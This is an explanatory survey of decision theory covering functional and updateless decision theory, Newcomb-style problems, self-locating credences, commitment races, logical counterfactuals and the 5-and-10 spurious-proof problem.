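The graph can accommodate the minus sign, because an arrow from the sum to a display can stand for any rule, including "show the negative". Under both interpretations, the foreign calculator would display something else if the sum were different. The agent in Newcomb's problem needs to know whether the box would be full, and the predictor's notation is irrelevant to that. But this reply works only if the translation between the two processes is reasonably simple. With an elaborate enough translation table, one could read the agent's choice off the vibrations of a rock, and then everything would count as depending on everything. FDT needs a limit on which translations count, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not provide one. They stay neutral on what computations are and leave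 open how an agent identifies the dependencies, though they note that people are fairly good at noticing when somebody is predicting them.

Sameness also depends on how finely one describes a function's input. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2018) objects to FDT with the case of a man deciding whether to have children. The man is sure that children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT, so if FDT advised against having children, he would probably not exist. Schwarz takes FDT to recommend having children.

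Whether the father's choice depends on the son's is less clear than the example suggests. The node FDT(P, G, x) includes the agent's entire model and observations, and no son has exactly the beliefs his father had. On a strict reading, they use different nodes, so the father's choice does not depend on the son's. But that reading would also separate twins who wear different shoes, and no two people would ever count as running the same procedure. An agent could instead ignore differences that do not affect the reasoning, or draw an arrow between two similar nodes. Either way, she has to judge for herself which similarities matter, and can't settle the question just by checking whether the functions are identical.

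MacAskill's other objection is that an FDT agent would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, the problem that motivates the theory. The predictor may simply know that Scots tend to take one box and the English both, or may have watched the agent's earlier behaviour. Either method is enough for a Newcomb problem if it works better than chance. But nothing in such a predictor resembles the agent's algorithm, so an FDT agent takes both boxes.

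Defenders of FDT can accept this. If nationality alone determines whether the box is full, the case is like the smoking lesion problem, and taking both boxes is right for the same reason that smoking is right there. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a predictor who builds an accurate model of the agent, so their argument for one-boxing does not apply to a predictor who relies only on nationality. Nationality would also probably not remain an accurate cue, because Scots and English people would choose alike if they all came to follow the same theory.

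MacAskill also argues that there is no sharp line between a cue and a model. As the predictor gradually becomes more sophisticated, FDT must at some point switch from recommending both boxes to recommending one. A calculation makes this switch look less arbitrary. Suppose the predictor runs the agent's program with probability r and otherwise checks the passport. Taking one box instead of two then raises the expected contents of the closed box by r × $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, so it is better once r exceeds 0.1%. Its advantage grows smoothly with r, and the recommendation changes where the advantage passes zero, as in any choice between gambles. An agent who does not know the predictor's method can do the same calculation, with r as her credence that it is a simulation. The calculation cannot be applied to a single process that only partly resembles her reasoning until someone puts a number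 on the resemblance.

### Could the agent be the simulation?

A causal decision theorist may not need a new kind of dependence. If the predictor runs an accurate simulation, the simulated agent has the same thoughts as the real one and seems to see the same boxes. The agent therefore cannot tell whether she is real or simulated. Scott Aaronson suggested this idea in 2005, and Radford Neal in 2006.

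Suppose she gives each possibility a credence of ½. If she is in the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. If she is the real agent, it costs her $1,000. Taking one box is therefore better by

½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500.

She needs only a credence above 1/1,001 that she is in a simulation. The calculation assumes that the simulated agent cares about what the real one wins. Each instance of the agent causes either the prediction or the real act, whereas in FDT a single choice affects both.

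The agent's credences are harder to assign when she doesn't know how many simulations there are. For example, a predictor with 75% accuracy might toss a coin. On heads, he fills the closed box at random, and on tails, he simulates the agent and fills it if the simulation takes one box. "Halfing" gives heads and tails equal credence, then divides the credence for tails between the simulation and the real agent. "Thirding" weights each situation she might be in by how often it is expected to occur. Here, three situations are equally frequent: the real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation.

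| Rule | Credence in being the simulation | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/4 | $249,250 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | $332,667 |

Both rules favour one box, but only thirding has a simple relation to the ex ante values. The policy of taking one box is worth $750,000 and the policy of taking both is worth $251,000, a difference of $499,000. Dividing this by 1.5, the average number of times the agent decides, gives $332,667, which is the advantage of one box under thirding. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if everything that depends on the agent is an exact copy of her, a policy with the best ex ante value is always ratifiable for a CDT agent who uses thirding. This means that if she assumes she follows that policy, she sees no reason to depart from it.

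Most predictors are not exact copies. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* extends the result to any part of the world, or dependant, whose own policy is a function F of the agent's policy. Sometimes one can invent simulations that produce F. For example, suppose that when an agent cooperates with probability p, her twin cooperates with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³.

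The twin behaves as if she ran three simulations of the agent, then followed the majority with probability 5/6 and did the opposite with probability 1/6. Simulations can describe the twin's behavior exactly in this way only if F can be written as a polynomial in the action probabilities with no negative coefficients, which excludes a square root, for example.

The paper's more general method, Generalised Generalised Thirding, needs no such story. It looks only at how the dependant responds to a small change in the agent's policy, from π towards π′:

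F(π + ε(π′ − π)) ≈ F(π) + ε · ρ · (τ(π′) − F(π)).

The weight ρ measures how strongly the dependant responds, and τ(π′) is the policy it moves towards. The agent's credence that she is the dependant is proportional to ρ multiplied by the expected number of times the dependant acts. She assumes that if she is the dependant and chooses a, the resulting act follows τ(a). For a single faithful simulation, ρ = 1 and τ(a) = a, which gives ordinary thirding. If the dependant does not respond to her at all, ρ can be zero.

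The main theorem states that if F is differentiable, a policy π is ratifiable for a CDT agent with these credences exactly when

∂E[u | π] / ∂π(a) ≤ 0 for every action a.

The derivative is the rate at which the ex ante value changes as probability shifts towards a. A policy with the highest ex ante value always meets this condition, because otherwise a small shift would raise that value.

Bad policies can be ratifiable too. Suppose a predictor runs two simulations and fills the closed box only if both take one box, so that F(p) = p². An agent who is certain to take both boxes has a credence of 2/3 that she is in one of the simulations. If she is, the other simulation still takes both boxes, so she cannot get the closed box filled by taking one. If she is the real agent, taking one box costs her $1,000. Always taking both boxes is therefore ratifiable, with a payout of $1,000, and so is always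 taking one, with a payout of $1,000,000. In another of the paper's examples, the twin with the cubic function decides twice and must cooperate both times to help the agent. The best policy is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.88 and the worst is to cooperate with a probability of about 0.36, and both are ratifiable. The theorem thus shows that a CDT agent *can* defend the best policy, but not that she will arrive at it.

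The theorem also requires the dependants to randomise independently each time they act, and its condition on F excludes some familiar predictors. For Nozick's predictor, who punishes any randomising, F jumps from 0 to 1 when p reaches 1. A predictor who fills the box whenever p is at least ½ causes a deeper problem. Tossing a fair coin is the best policy there, but a CDT agent will do it only if she is indifferent between the two acts. If her credences make her indifferent when the open box holds $1,000, they will not do so when it holds $2,000, although tossing the coin is still best, and the paper does not allow credences to depend on the payoffs. The paper proves that no general repair is possible, because there is a decision problem whose only best policy is not ratifiable under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two mild conditions. The theory must give some credence to being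 an exact copy whenever one might exist, and none to being in situations that cannot occur.

The function F also leaves the original question unanswered. It describes what the agent expects of the dependant given her own policy, and that expectation can come from a cue as easily as from a simulation. The paper acknowledges this and defines the ex ante value evidentially. If a predictor relies on the agent's DNA at birth, no commitment she makes later can causally affect the prediction, and a CDT agent who planned ahead would still plan to take both boxes. The argument that she might be the simulation is strongest where a simulation exists. For other predictors, the paper suggests that she might identify with anything that is certain to act as she does, however it works, but this is much harder to believe when the predictor has only proved a theorem about her.

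Another option is to call the link itself causal. Price (2011), in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, compares it to a crystal ball that reliably shows how coins will land. One can say that the chances are still even but the ball gives a reason to ignore them, or that the chances themselves are strange. Price prefers the second description, and for the same reason describes the most supernatural Newcomb problems as cases of strange causation, in which a causal decision theorist should take one box. In more realistic cases he sides with the two-boxers. Price expects the objection that this only changes the meaning of "causation", and replies that any account of causation has to explain why causal beliefs should guide choices. If he is right, whether subjunctive dependence is "really" causal matters less than which correlations an agent should keep relying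 on when she imagines choosing differently.

### Do predictors reward irrationality?

Many causal decision theorists are not persuaded by this. In *Why would you do that?*, Schwarz calls two-boxing clearly right and worries only about how to state CDT precisely. On this view, one-boxers are richer because the predictor gives better options to people who will choose badly. Lewis, whom Price quotes, said that one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded" and that this proves nothing about who chooses well. Lewis considered the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

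Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a decision problem can reward a bad theory. A predictor could pay everyone who always picks the alphabetically first option, and nobody would conclude that this is a sensible way to choose. But that predictor pays people for how they decide, whereas Newcomb's predictor considers only what they will do. Anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore consider Newcomb's problem fair and the alphabet problem unfair. They add that a causal decision theorist cannot assume that one-boxing is irrational, since that is the point in dispute.

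They also deny that the dominance argument is neutral. The argument compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed, which they compare to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the true sum stays the same. If we instead hold fixed the link between the act and an accurate prediction, taking both boxes makes the agent poorer. Each theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance cannot decide between them.

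A two-boxer can accept that the test is fair and still ask why its results should matter to someone already standing in front of the boxes. If the test is fair, it is reasonable to compare ways of deciding by their average winnings, but it does not follow that this comparison should guide a particular choice.

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, it is harder to argue that somebody is rewarding irrationality, because nobody pays the agents for how they choose. Two CDT agents get $1,000 each because each faces someone who reasons as she does. Each can say, as in any prisoner's dilemma, that she did the best she could given what the other did, but she can't blame a predictor for her payoff.

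## How does updateless decision theory choose a policy?

An updateless agent compares whole policies, including everything that would be true under each one. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, Vladimir Nesov introduced the counterfactual mugging in March 2009, and that August Wei Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on the forum LessWrong. Dai's post described the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT), though it did not yet use that name.

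### The world as a set of programs

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an AI. The algorithm has its own source code S and a string X that holds all its memories and sensory data, and it must output a string Y. Dai asks what would follow if S, on input X, returned Y instead of another string Z.

Dai begins with how other programs can depend on the agent's program, S. If a program P calls S as a subroutine with input X and S returns Y, one can trace what P does next. P depends on S's output just as much if it instead contains a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. The dependence can also be partial, for example if the subroutine returns only the first bit of S's output or matches S on only some inputs. Dai treats the physical universe as a program with S somewhere inside it.

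The agent does not know which program its universe is, so it has a list of programs P₁, P₂, … and a utility function U over their runs E₁, E₂, … For each output Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over these runs. It then picks the Y with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …).

If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in the others, they can be represented by a probability for each program and a utility for each run. P_Y comes from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", which Dai used as a placeholder because he had no method for working out what a given output would imply.

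The formula does not condition on X. An ordinary Bayesian agent would discard every world in which it does not observe X and rescale the probabilities of the rest. In Dai's scheme, the agent uses X only to identify which output of S it is choosing, and worlds in which S never receives X stay in the sum. If their runs do not depend on the choice, these worlds add the same amount to every option and do not affect which one is best.

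Dai writes the counterfactual mugging as a short program. The agent, S, starts with $100. On heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S outputs that it will pay. On tails, it runs a predictor on S with the input "heads" and adds $10,000 if the predictor predicts that S will pay. Both branches therefore depend on the output S chooses when it receives "heads". Dai concludes that S should pay if paying makes the predictor sufficiently more likely to predict payment. With these sums, an increase of more than one percentage point is enough, because an increase of d gains ½ × d × $10,000 on average, while paying costs ½ × $100.

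Where nothing predicts the agent, the scheme gives the same answers as Bayesian updating. In another of Dai's examples, an urn holds five red and five white balls. The agent states a probability that the next ball is red before each draw, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that comes up. Suppose the first ball was red. The agent's output for that history matters only in the runs that begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the second ball is red too. It therefore contributes

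½ × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)]

to the average score, which is highest at p = 4/9. An agent that had updated on the first ball would also say 4/9. The only difference is the factor of ½, which does not affect the best p.

### Two copies that must act differently

In February 2010 Dai found a fault in his own scheme. Suppose a predictor copies an agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its number and chooses A or B without communicating with the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10; otherwise they get nothing.

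Copy 1 must work out what S(1) = A would imply about S(2). If it implies S(2) = A, then by symmetry S(1) = B implies S(2) = B, and both options look sure to fail. If it implies S(2) = B, then S(1) = B implies S(2) = A, and both options look equally good. Copy 1 might then pick A, but copy 2 reasons in the same way and may also pick A. The copies can succeed if their mathematical intuition happens to lead copy 1 to believe that only A succeeds and copy 2 to believe that only B does, but whoever supplied those beliefs would already have solved the problem.

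Dai's fix was to have the agent choose a map from inputs to outputs before using its input. The agent works out what every possible map would imply, picks the best one, and then looks up the output for its actual input. Two of the four maps here earn the $10. Both copies run the same program, so they break the tie in the same way. If they settle on "A for 1, B for 2", the first copy plays A and the second plays B.

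People now call the 2009 scheme UDT1 or UDT1.0, and the repaired one UDT1.1. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a map f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where M(f, E) is the probability the agent gives to the run E if it implements f. The agent finds the map f* with the highest value and returns f*(X). Once it has stored f*, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

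A map from inputs to outputs is a policy, so an acausal hypothesis H can do the work of M. UDT1.1 then chooses the policy π with the highest value of

V(π) = Σₕ H(h | π) · u(h).

This is the lamp machine's formula with H(h | π) in place of the environment's probabilities. An agent with several hypotheses averages their values, using weights that it never revises. (Infra-Bayesianism also compares whole policies, but ranks them by their worst case.) The two-copies problem fits this form too. If a copy is equally likely to be either number, its payoff after seeing 1 and choosing A depends on the action the policy assigns to 2.

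### The three problems under the rule

With an infallible predictor, the rule gives the familiar values: paying the mugger is worth $4,950 and refusing is worth $0, while paying the blackmailer is worth −$10,990 and refusing is worth −$10,000. An updateless agent therefore pays the mugger and refuses the blackmailer. In the mugging, its policy only changes the payoff on the branch where nobody asks for money, whereas in the blackmail it changes how often the letter comes.

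With a predictor that is right 99% of the time about the agent's response to a full box, the four policies in the transparent Newcomb problem have these values:

| If full | If empty | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|
| large box only | large box only | $990,000 |
| large box only | both | $990,010 |
| both | large box only | $10,010 |
| both | both | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes when the large one is empty adds $10 or $990 to the expected payoff, depending on the other entry. Taking only the large box when it is full adds about $979,000 or $980,000. Since the best choice for each entry doesn't depend on the other, an agent can choose them one at a time, and UDT1.0 does as well as UDT1.1. The two copies need UDT1.1 because the best answer for one number depends on the answer for the other.

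### The cost of comparing every policy

Alex Appel's *UDT1.01* (2024), the first post in a series, works out how much computation UDT1.1 needs. With |A| actions, |O| observations and n steps, the agent has to compare roughly |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ policies. Two actions, two observations and ten steps give 2¹⁰²³ policies, a number with 308 digits. Describing a typical policy-dependent environment takes even more numbers than there are policies, because the probability of the next observation can differ for every history and policy.

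In general, an agent can be sure of finding the best policy only by checking every policy, because for any policy one can invent an environment that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all others. Appel rules out most policy-dependent environments and looks for a local optimum, as in UDT1.0, without trying to coordinate the agent's choices across branches. This search can get stuck. Suppose two copies of an agent get $5 each if both choose A, $10 each if both choose B, and nothing if they differ. If the policy is A for both copies, an agent that can change only one copy's choice will keep it, because either change lowers the payoff to zero. Appel expects local optima to be good enough in practice.

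### Acting on a policy as evidence

Evidential decision theory (EDT) can also take a whole policy into account without being updateless. Everitt and colleagues use an example to show the difference between treating the next action as evidence and treating the entire future policy as evidence. An agent has a 50% chance of carrying a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can first see a doctor, who can remove the parasite, and it may later meet a kitten. The illness lowers the agent's utility by 10 units, and seeing the doctor lowers it by 4.

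An agent that counts only its next action as evidence expects to lose 5 units if it stays at home, so it goes to the doctor. The other agent also counts as evidence that it would not pet a kitten if it met one. In this example, kittens turn up 80% of the time. Infected agents leave them alone with probability 0.2, and healthy agents with probability 0.8. The plan not to pet a kitten is therefore consistent with 36% of infected histories and 84% of healthy ones, so the agent's probability of having the parasite falls from 50% to 30%. It now expects to lose only 3 units at home, so it skips the doctor.

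Everitt and colleagues consider whether such an agent could make rain less likely by planning to do something very out of character if it rains. Suppose rain has a probability of one half, and the agent would take the strange action in the rain only 1% of the time. Histories that fit the plan then have a total weight of 0.005 with rain and 0.5 without it, so the probability of rain given the plan is about 1%. They reply that most such plans are not time consistent, because once it rains the strange action would usually not look best.

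An updateless agent keeps to its plan after it sees the rain, so it cannot give this reply. It needs a model of what is likely given that it has a policy, rather than given that it has acted in accordance with one. If nothing in the world predicts the agent, H(h | π) gives rain a probability of one half under every policy, and the agent gains nothing from the strange plan.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a CDT agent makes the same forecast of its next observation whether it intervenes on its next action or on all its future actions, because an intervention does not affect anything that comes before it. To account for a predictor, a causal decision theorist therefore has to intervene on something earlier than the actions.

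### Six theories in one scheme

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, provide such a variable. Their graphs have one node for the agent's decision and another for its decision rule, which is its policy. The rule determines the decision, and a predictor's forecast depends on the rule. They then classify theories by whether the agent evaluates a decision in light of its observations or a rule without them, and by how it evaluates. An evidential agent conditions, a causal agent intervenes on a physical variable, and a functional agent intervenes on a logical one, the output of its decision function wherever something computes it. This gives six theories:

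| Theory | What the agent varies | Uses the observation? | Transparent Newcomb, box full | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | decision, by conditioning | yes | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | decision, by physical intervention | yes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional | decision, by logical intervention | yes | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | rule, by conditioning | no | one box | cooperate |
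| Updateless CDT | rule, by physical intervention | no | one box | defect |
| Functional decision theory (FDT) | rule, by logical intervention | no | one box | cooperate |

The column for the transparent Newcomb problem depends only on whether the agent uses its observation. An updateless causal decision theorist takes one box there, since changing her rule changes the forecast. She still defects against her twin, because she imagines changing only her own rule while the twin's stays the same. The agents in the twin problem observe nothing before they choose, so becoming updateless does not change their choices.

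MacDermott and colleagues stress that to act as it would have committed to act, an agent must both evaluate rules instead of decisions and stop conditioning on what it sees. An agent that compares rules but takes the full box as given will still take both boxes.

Forecasting an entry of the agent's policy, such as its response to a full box, can keep such problems consistent. Suppose the predictor instead forecast simply whether the agent will take one box, and showed the agent the result. An agent that takes one box exactly when the large box is empty would make every forecast false, so no predictor could be 99% accurate about it.

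Dai's theory is hard to place in the table. MacDermott and colleagues say it was intended to be evidential, but it seems to differ from updateless EDT on the smoking lesion, so they prefer to group it with FDT. They add that FDT, as Yudkowsky and Soares present it, selects only an action for the current observation, not a whole rule. It resembles UDT1.0 in this, and the two copies seem to pose the same difficulty for it. MacDermott and colleagues consider updateless EDT an adequate substitute for FDT in most cases, because updateless EDT requires only correlations between rules and outcomes.

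### Knowingly taking a loss

An updateless agent sometimes chooses an option that it knows to be worse. In counterfactual mugging, it hands over $100 after the coin has landed heads, even though it gets nothing back. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that taking both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem is rational because it guarantees an extra $1,000.

MacAskill's critique of FDT contains a harsher case, called Bomb. A person must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free but may contain a bomb that would burn her to death. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put a bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation took the right box. The predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that she predicted "right" and that the left box contains a bomb. The person is alone in the universe and will never face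 another predictor. FDT recommends the left box, which MacAskill considers obviously wrong.

Suppose the simulated person reads the same note, and let D be the dollar value the agent places on her own life. If her policy is to take the left box on reading the note, she burns to death only when the predictor errs, about once in a trillion trillion cases, so the policy's expected cost is 10⁻²⁴ × D. A policy of taking the right box costs almost exactly $100. The left box is therefore better ex ante unless D is more than 10²⁶ dollars.

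Defenders of updatelessness can accept this and say that the case feels compelling only because it describes the one unlucky person. That is a stronger reason to adopt the policy beforehand than to carry it out after learning that you are that person.

Another reply is that if the person's policy is to take the left box, she should be almost certain on reading the note that she is the simulation. Under that policy, the simulation always reads the note, while the real person reads it once in a trillion trillion cases. Taking the left box then saves the real person $100. This reply does not help if the case stipulates that she knows she is real.

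*Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) takes a more radical view of the mugging, in which heads and tails are two universes of equal weight and the decision affects both. Paying is then not a loss, because it yields the $10,000 in the other universe. But if the coin landed only one way, the agent still needs a reason to care about a payoff that nobody receives.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* keeps the advice but changes its justification. It suggests that an agent in these cases is cooperating with its past self, a consideration separate from decision theory, and that people who find the advice absurd will accept it more easily in this form. Most people think that someone should sometimes keep a promise even when keeping it leaves them worse off. But the person in Bomb never promised anything, so she would have to treat a commitment she would have wanted to make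 as one she had made, a step that a two-boxer will reject.

The verdict on Bomb also depends on how much the agent trusted the predictor to begin with. If she values her life at $10 million, the two policies have the same expected cost when the average error rate is about one in 100,000. A one-in-a-thousand prior chance that the predictor is only 99% accurate is enough to bring the average that high. With any more doubt than that, an updateless agent takes the right box.

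### Which prior?

According to *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on LessWrong, the best policy is the one that looks best given the agent's prior beliefs. This doesn't specify when the agent held those beliefs. If somebody builds an agent after the mugger's coin has landed and gives it a prior that already includes the result, the agent has no reason to pay.

A comment under Dai's 2009 post suggests judging an agent's outputs from its creator's point of view. Suppose the creator had enough time and computing power to list the best output for every possible input. The agent should return the output listed for the input it has received. It would pay the mugger, because a creator who did not yet know how the coin would land would want it to. Another reader named this "pass the buck" decision theory, which is a fair name because the proposal gives the creator no advice.

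The agent also has to decide how much mathematics the prior should contain. Suppose the mugger replaces the coin with the millionth digit of π, asks for $100 if the digit is even, and pays $10,000 if it is odd and the agent would have paid on even. The digit is in fact even, let us say, and the agent can compute it. A prior that includes all of mathematics gives "odd" a probability of zero, so the agent refuses. If the prior gives "odd" a probability q, paying is worth

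q × $10,000 − (1 − q) × $100,

which is positive once q exceeds 1/101. A prior that treats the digit like a coin toss therefore favours paying.

Removing as much mathematical knowledge as possible from the prior would leave the agent open to exploitation. A mugger who knows more arithmetic than the prior contains could choose only questions whose true answers cost the agent money, so the agent would pay every time and never be owed $10,000. The agent also needs some mathematics to work out what the predictor's program does. Dai's post leaves the choice of how much knowledge to keep to the mathematical intuition, and no later version of the theory has a generally accepted way to make that choice.

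Appel thinks the choice of prior hides most of the difficulty. An agent that follows UDT1.1 relies on an enormous amount of information about the world, and the problem description includes all of it from the start without explaining where it came from. In *UDT1.01*, Appel predicts that any prior for which people can prove good results will turn out to favour a small, well-structured class of environments that an agent could learn about. Somebody has to put into the prior whatever the agent does not learn, which weakens the complaint that an updateless agent should not need to learn anything.

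Dai suggested a prior over every mathematical structure. He pointed out that these structures need not exist physically, because the agent might just have preferences about what happens in them. In that case, the prior's weights partly describe what the agent cares about, and no observation could show them to be wrong.

Open-minded updatelessness, a proposal from 2023, deals with priors that leave something out. When such an agent thinks of a possibility it had never considered, it revises its prior as if the possibility had been there all along, and then chooses its policy again. It still does not update on ordinary observations. Suppose an agent that pays muggers realises that some of them may never toss a coin and always announce heads. If it gives honest muggers a share s of its revised prior, paying is worth

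s × $4,950 − (1 − s) × $100,

and it goes on paying as long as s is above about 2%. Having just heard "heads" does not enter into the calculation.

It seems sensible to let an agent revise its policy when it thinks of a new possibility, since a commitment made without considering fraud, for example, is hard to defend. But agents often think of new possibilities because of something they have seen, and then it is unclear whether they are widening the prior or updating it. Other people can also exploit an agent whose policy changes whenever someone gives it a new idea.

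### Races to commit

The mugger and the blackmailer respond to the agent's policy, but the agent does not have to respond to theirs. When two agents can predict each other, each would like its own policy to be fixed so that the other has to respond to it. Suppose two agents are dividing $100. Each demands $40 or $60, and both get nothing if the demands add up to more than $100. If one agent can see that the other will demand $60 whatever happens, it gets $40 by demanding $40 and nothing by demanding $60.

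Under CDT, the second agent gives in and takes $40. An updateless agent may reason that if its policy were to demand $60 even against a committed opponent, an opponent that predicted this policy would not have committed. It therefore has a reason to demand $60 even after seeing the commitment. If both agents reason this way, both get nothing.

Regardless of the order of events in time, each agent benefits if the other treats its policy as given, so each has a reason to settle its policy before it thinks carefully about the other. This commitment race pushes both agents to decide early, while they know little, which makes their priors more likely to leave out something important. Open-mindedness would let an agent withdraw from a hasty commitment, but an opponent that foresees this may hold out until it does.

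Dai suspected in 2010 that logical correlations between agents would not be enough to produce fair outcomes. Correlations had not been enough even for two copies of the same agent until he told the copies to optimise a shared map. Agents with different programs and goals have no shared map to optimise, so he thought they might need an explicit rule for combining their preferences fairly.

By 2023 he was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track, partly because of commitment races. Selfish preferences also troubled him. The utility function in his scheme ranges over the runs of whole programs, so it can't express a preference about what happens to "me" as opposed to an identical copy. People seem to have such preferences, which change when a person is copied. Beforehand, the person may care equally about both future copies, but afterwards each copy may care only about itself.

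In another of his puzzles, 99% of agents are updateless and 1% follow CDT. They meet at random for a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the twin case, and they can't tell who is who. The updateless agents cooperate, because they would get only $1,000 each if they all defected. They average $990,000, while the CDT agents defect and average $991,000. This does not show that the updateless agents should defect, but it is awkward for anyone who argues for updateless decision theory on the grounds that its followers end up richer.

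## How can an agent reason about a policy it will not adopt?

Updateless decision theory compares every policy, so it needs a payoff even for the policies the agent won't adopt. An agent that is given a complete acausal hypothesis can look those payoffs up. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that whoever states a decision problem in this way has already solved most of it, by separating the agent from the world so that other agents could be put in its place. An agent inside the world may have only a description of a world that contains its own program. It then has to work out for itself what would happen if that program behaved differently.

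### Supposing something mathematically false

A deterministic program's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like 6288 + 1048 = 7336. If an agent is such a program and will pay the mugger, it supposes a mathematical falsehood when it asks what would happen if it refused. A claim about what would be true if a computation had a different output is called a logical counterfactual.

In classical logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. If an agent will pay, then "if I refuse, I win $10,000" and "if I refuse, I win nothing" are both true, and the agent could prove both given its own source code and enough time. Conditional probabilities do not help either, since they are undefined for an act the agent is certain not to take.

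Causal models avoid this difficulty for ordinary events. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes an intervention as deleting one variable's equation and substituting the chosen value into all the other equations. Arithmetic is not made up of separate equations like these. Anyone who deletes 6288 + 1048 = 7336 has to decide whether 6288 + 1049 is still 7337, and the rules of addition do not let one sum change without the other.

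Philosophers call conditionals with an impossible "if" part counterpossibles. Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis judged "if A were true, B would be true" by looking at the possible worlds most like ours in which A is true. If A is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every counterpossible counts as true. Some philosophers accept this, while others want a logic in which some counterpossibles are false. *Stratified Counterpossible Logic* (2026) contributes to that debate.

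In functional decision theory, Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent ask what would happen if this very decision process reached a different conclusion, not if she used a different process. Schwarz objects that they do not explain how to compute probabilities under such a supposition, and he sees no obvious reason why it has to be a mathematical falsehood. The agent could instead suppose that her machine runs a different program, which is false but not contradictory. But then she would have to decide whether her twin's machine and the predictor's simulation also run it, which brings her back to the question she started with.

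### An agent that searches for proofs

Another approach is to take the "if" of classical logic at face value and look for proofs. Suppose the world is a program U that outputs the agent's payoff, and the agent is a program A that U runs along the way. A has the source code of both. (A standard programming trick lets a program refer to its own complete text.) The agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a set of axioms about whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. It proceeds as follows:

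1. For each act a, look for a payoff u such that PA proves "if A outputs a, then U outputs u".
2. Compare the payoffs.
3. Output the act with the highest payoff.

In Newcomb's problem, U runs A twice. The first run determines whether the closed box is filled, and the second determines which boxes the agent takes. The text of U alone implies that if A outputs "one box", the payoff is $1,000,000, and if A outputs "both", it is $1,000. If the agent proves both implications, it takes one box. For a problem with observations, it can search for the payoff of each policy instead of each act.

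This agent does not need to be told what depends on its output. If the world contains a disguised copy of A, the agent takes the copy into account if PA can prove that the copy gives the same output. Proofs therefore provide some of the information that FDT gets from a graph of subjunctive dependence. However, the agent may find other proofs first, and these could lead it to a bad choice.

### How the agent can end up with $5

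Suppose an agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and cares only about money. *5-and-10*, a reference page on LessWrong, describes informally how the agent's reasoning could go wrong. The agent knows that it always takes the larger sum, so it reasons that if it takes the $5, the $5 must be worth more than the $10. It therefore takes the $5.

Demski and Garrabrant give a precise version in which an agent, A, chooses between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. A spends some time searching for a proof of a sentence of the form "if A outputs 5, then U outputs x, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs y", where U is the world. If it finds one in which x is greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. The world pays out whichever bill the agent takes, so it seems that no proof with x greater than y should exist.

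Let P be the sentence "if A outputs 5, then U outputs 5, and if A outputs 10, then U outputs 0". One can argue as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves P.
2. The agent will eventually find the proof. Since 5 is more than 0, it takes the $5.
3. The first half of P is then true, because the world pays $5. The second half is also true, because A does not output 10 and a conditional with a false "if" part is true.
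4. So if PA proves P, then P is true.

This argument can be formalized in PA, using the code of the two programs. PA then proves P by Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents it as a strengthening of the self-reference behind Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The theorem states that **if PA proves "if P is provable, then P is true", then PA proves P**. If the agent searches for long enough, it finds the proof of P and takes the $5.

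Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. Every step is valid, and the agent never discovers a mistake because it never takes the $10. Thinking for longer would not help, since a long search leads the agent to the proof. People can also have strange ideas about acts they will not perform. Someone who knows she will take the $10 may think that she would have to be blind to take the $5, but she still takes the $10. The formal agent makes an equally absurd prediction about taking the $10, and takes the $5 because of it.

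This agent takes the $10 by default, but a proof can make it take the $5. Another agent could treat the bills equally and take whichever looks better in the first suitable proof it finds. If it looks at short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the honest proof is very short. But *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) shows that this agent may take the $5 if the world program does a long calculation before it pays out the $10. The honest proof has to include the calculation and gets longer, while the spurious proof can leave it out and stays about the same length. If the calculation ended in a payout of $0 instead, the same agent might correctly take the $5, but for a spurious reason.

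Readers of the 2011 post *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* discussed whether an agent could ignore any conditional whose shortest proof relies on its "if" part being false. The objection was that one can tweak a formal system to make some proofs longer than others, so whether the agent behaves sensibly would depend on proof lengths that have nothing to do with its decision.

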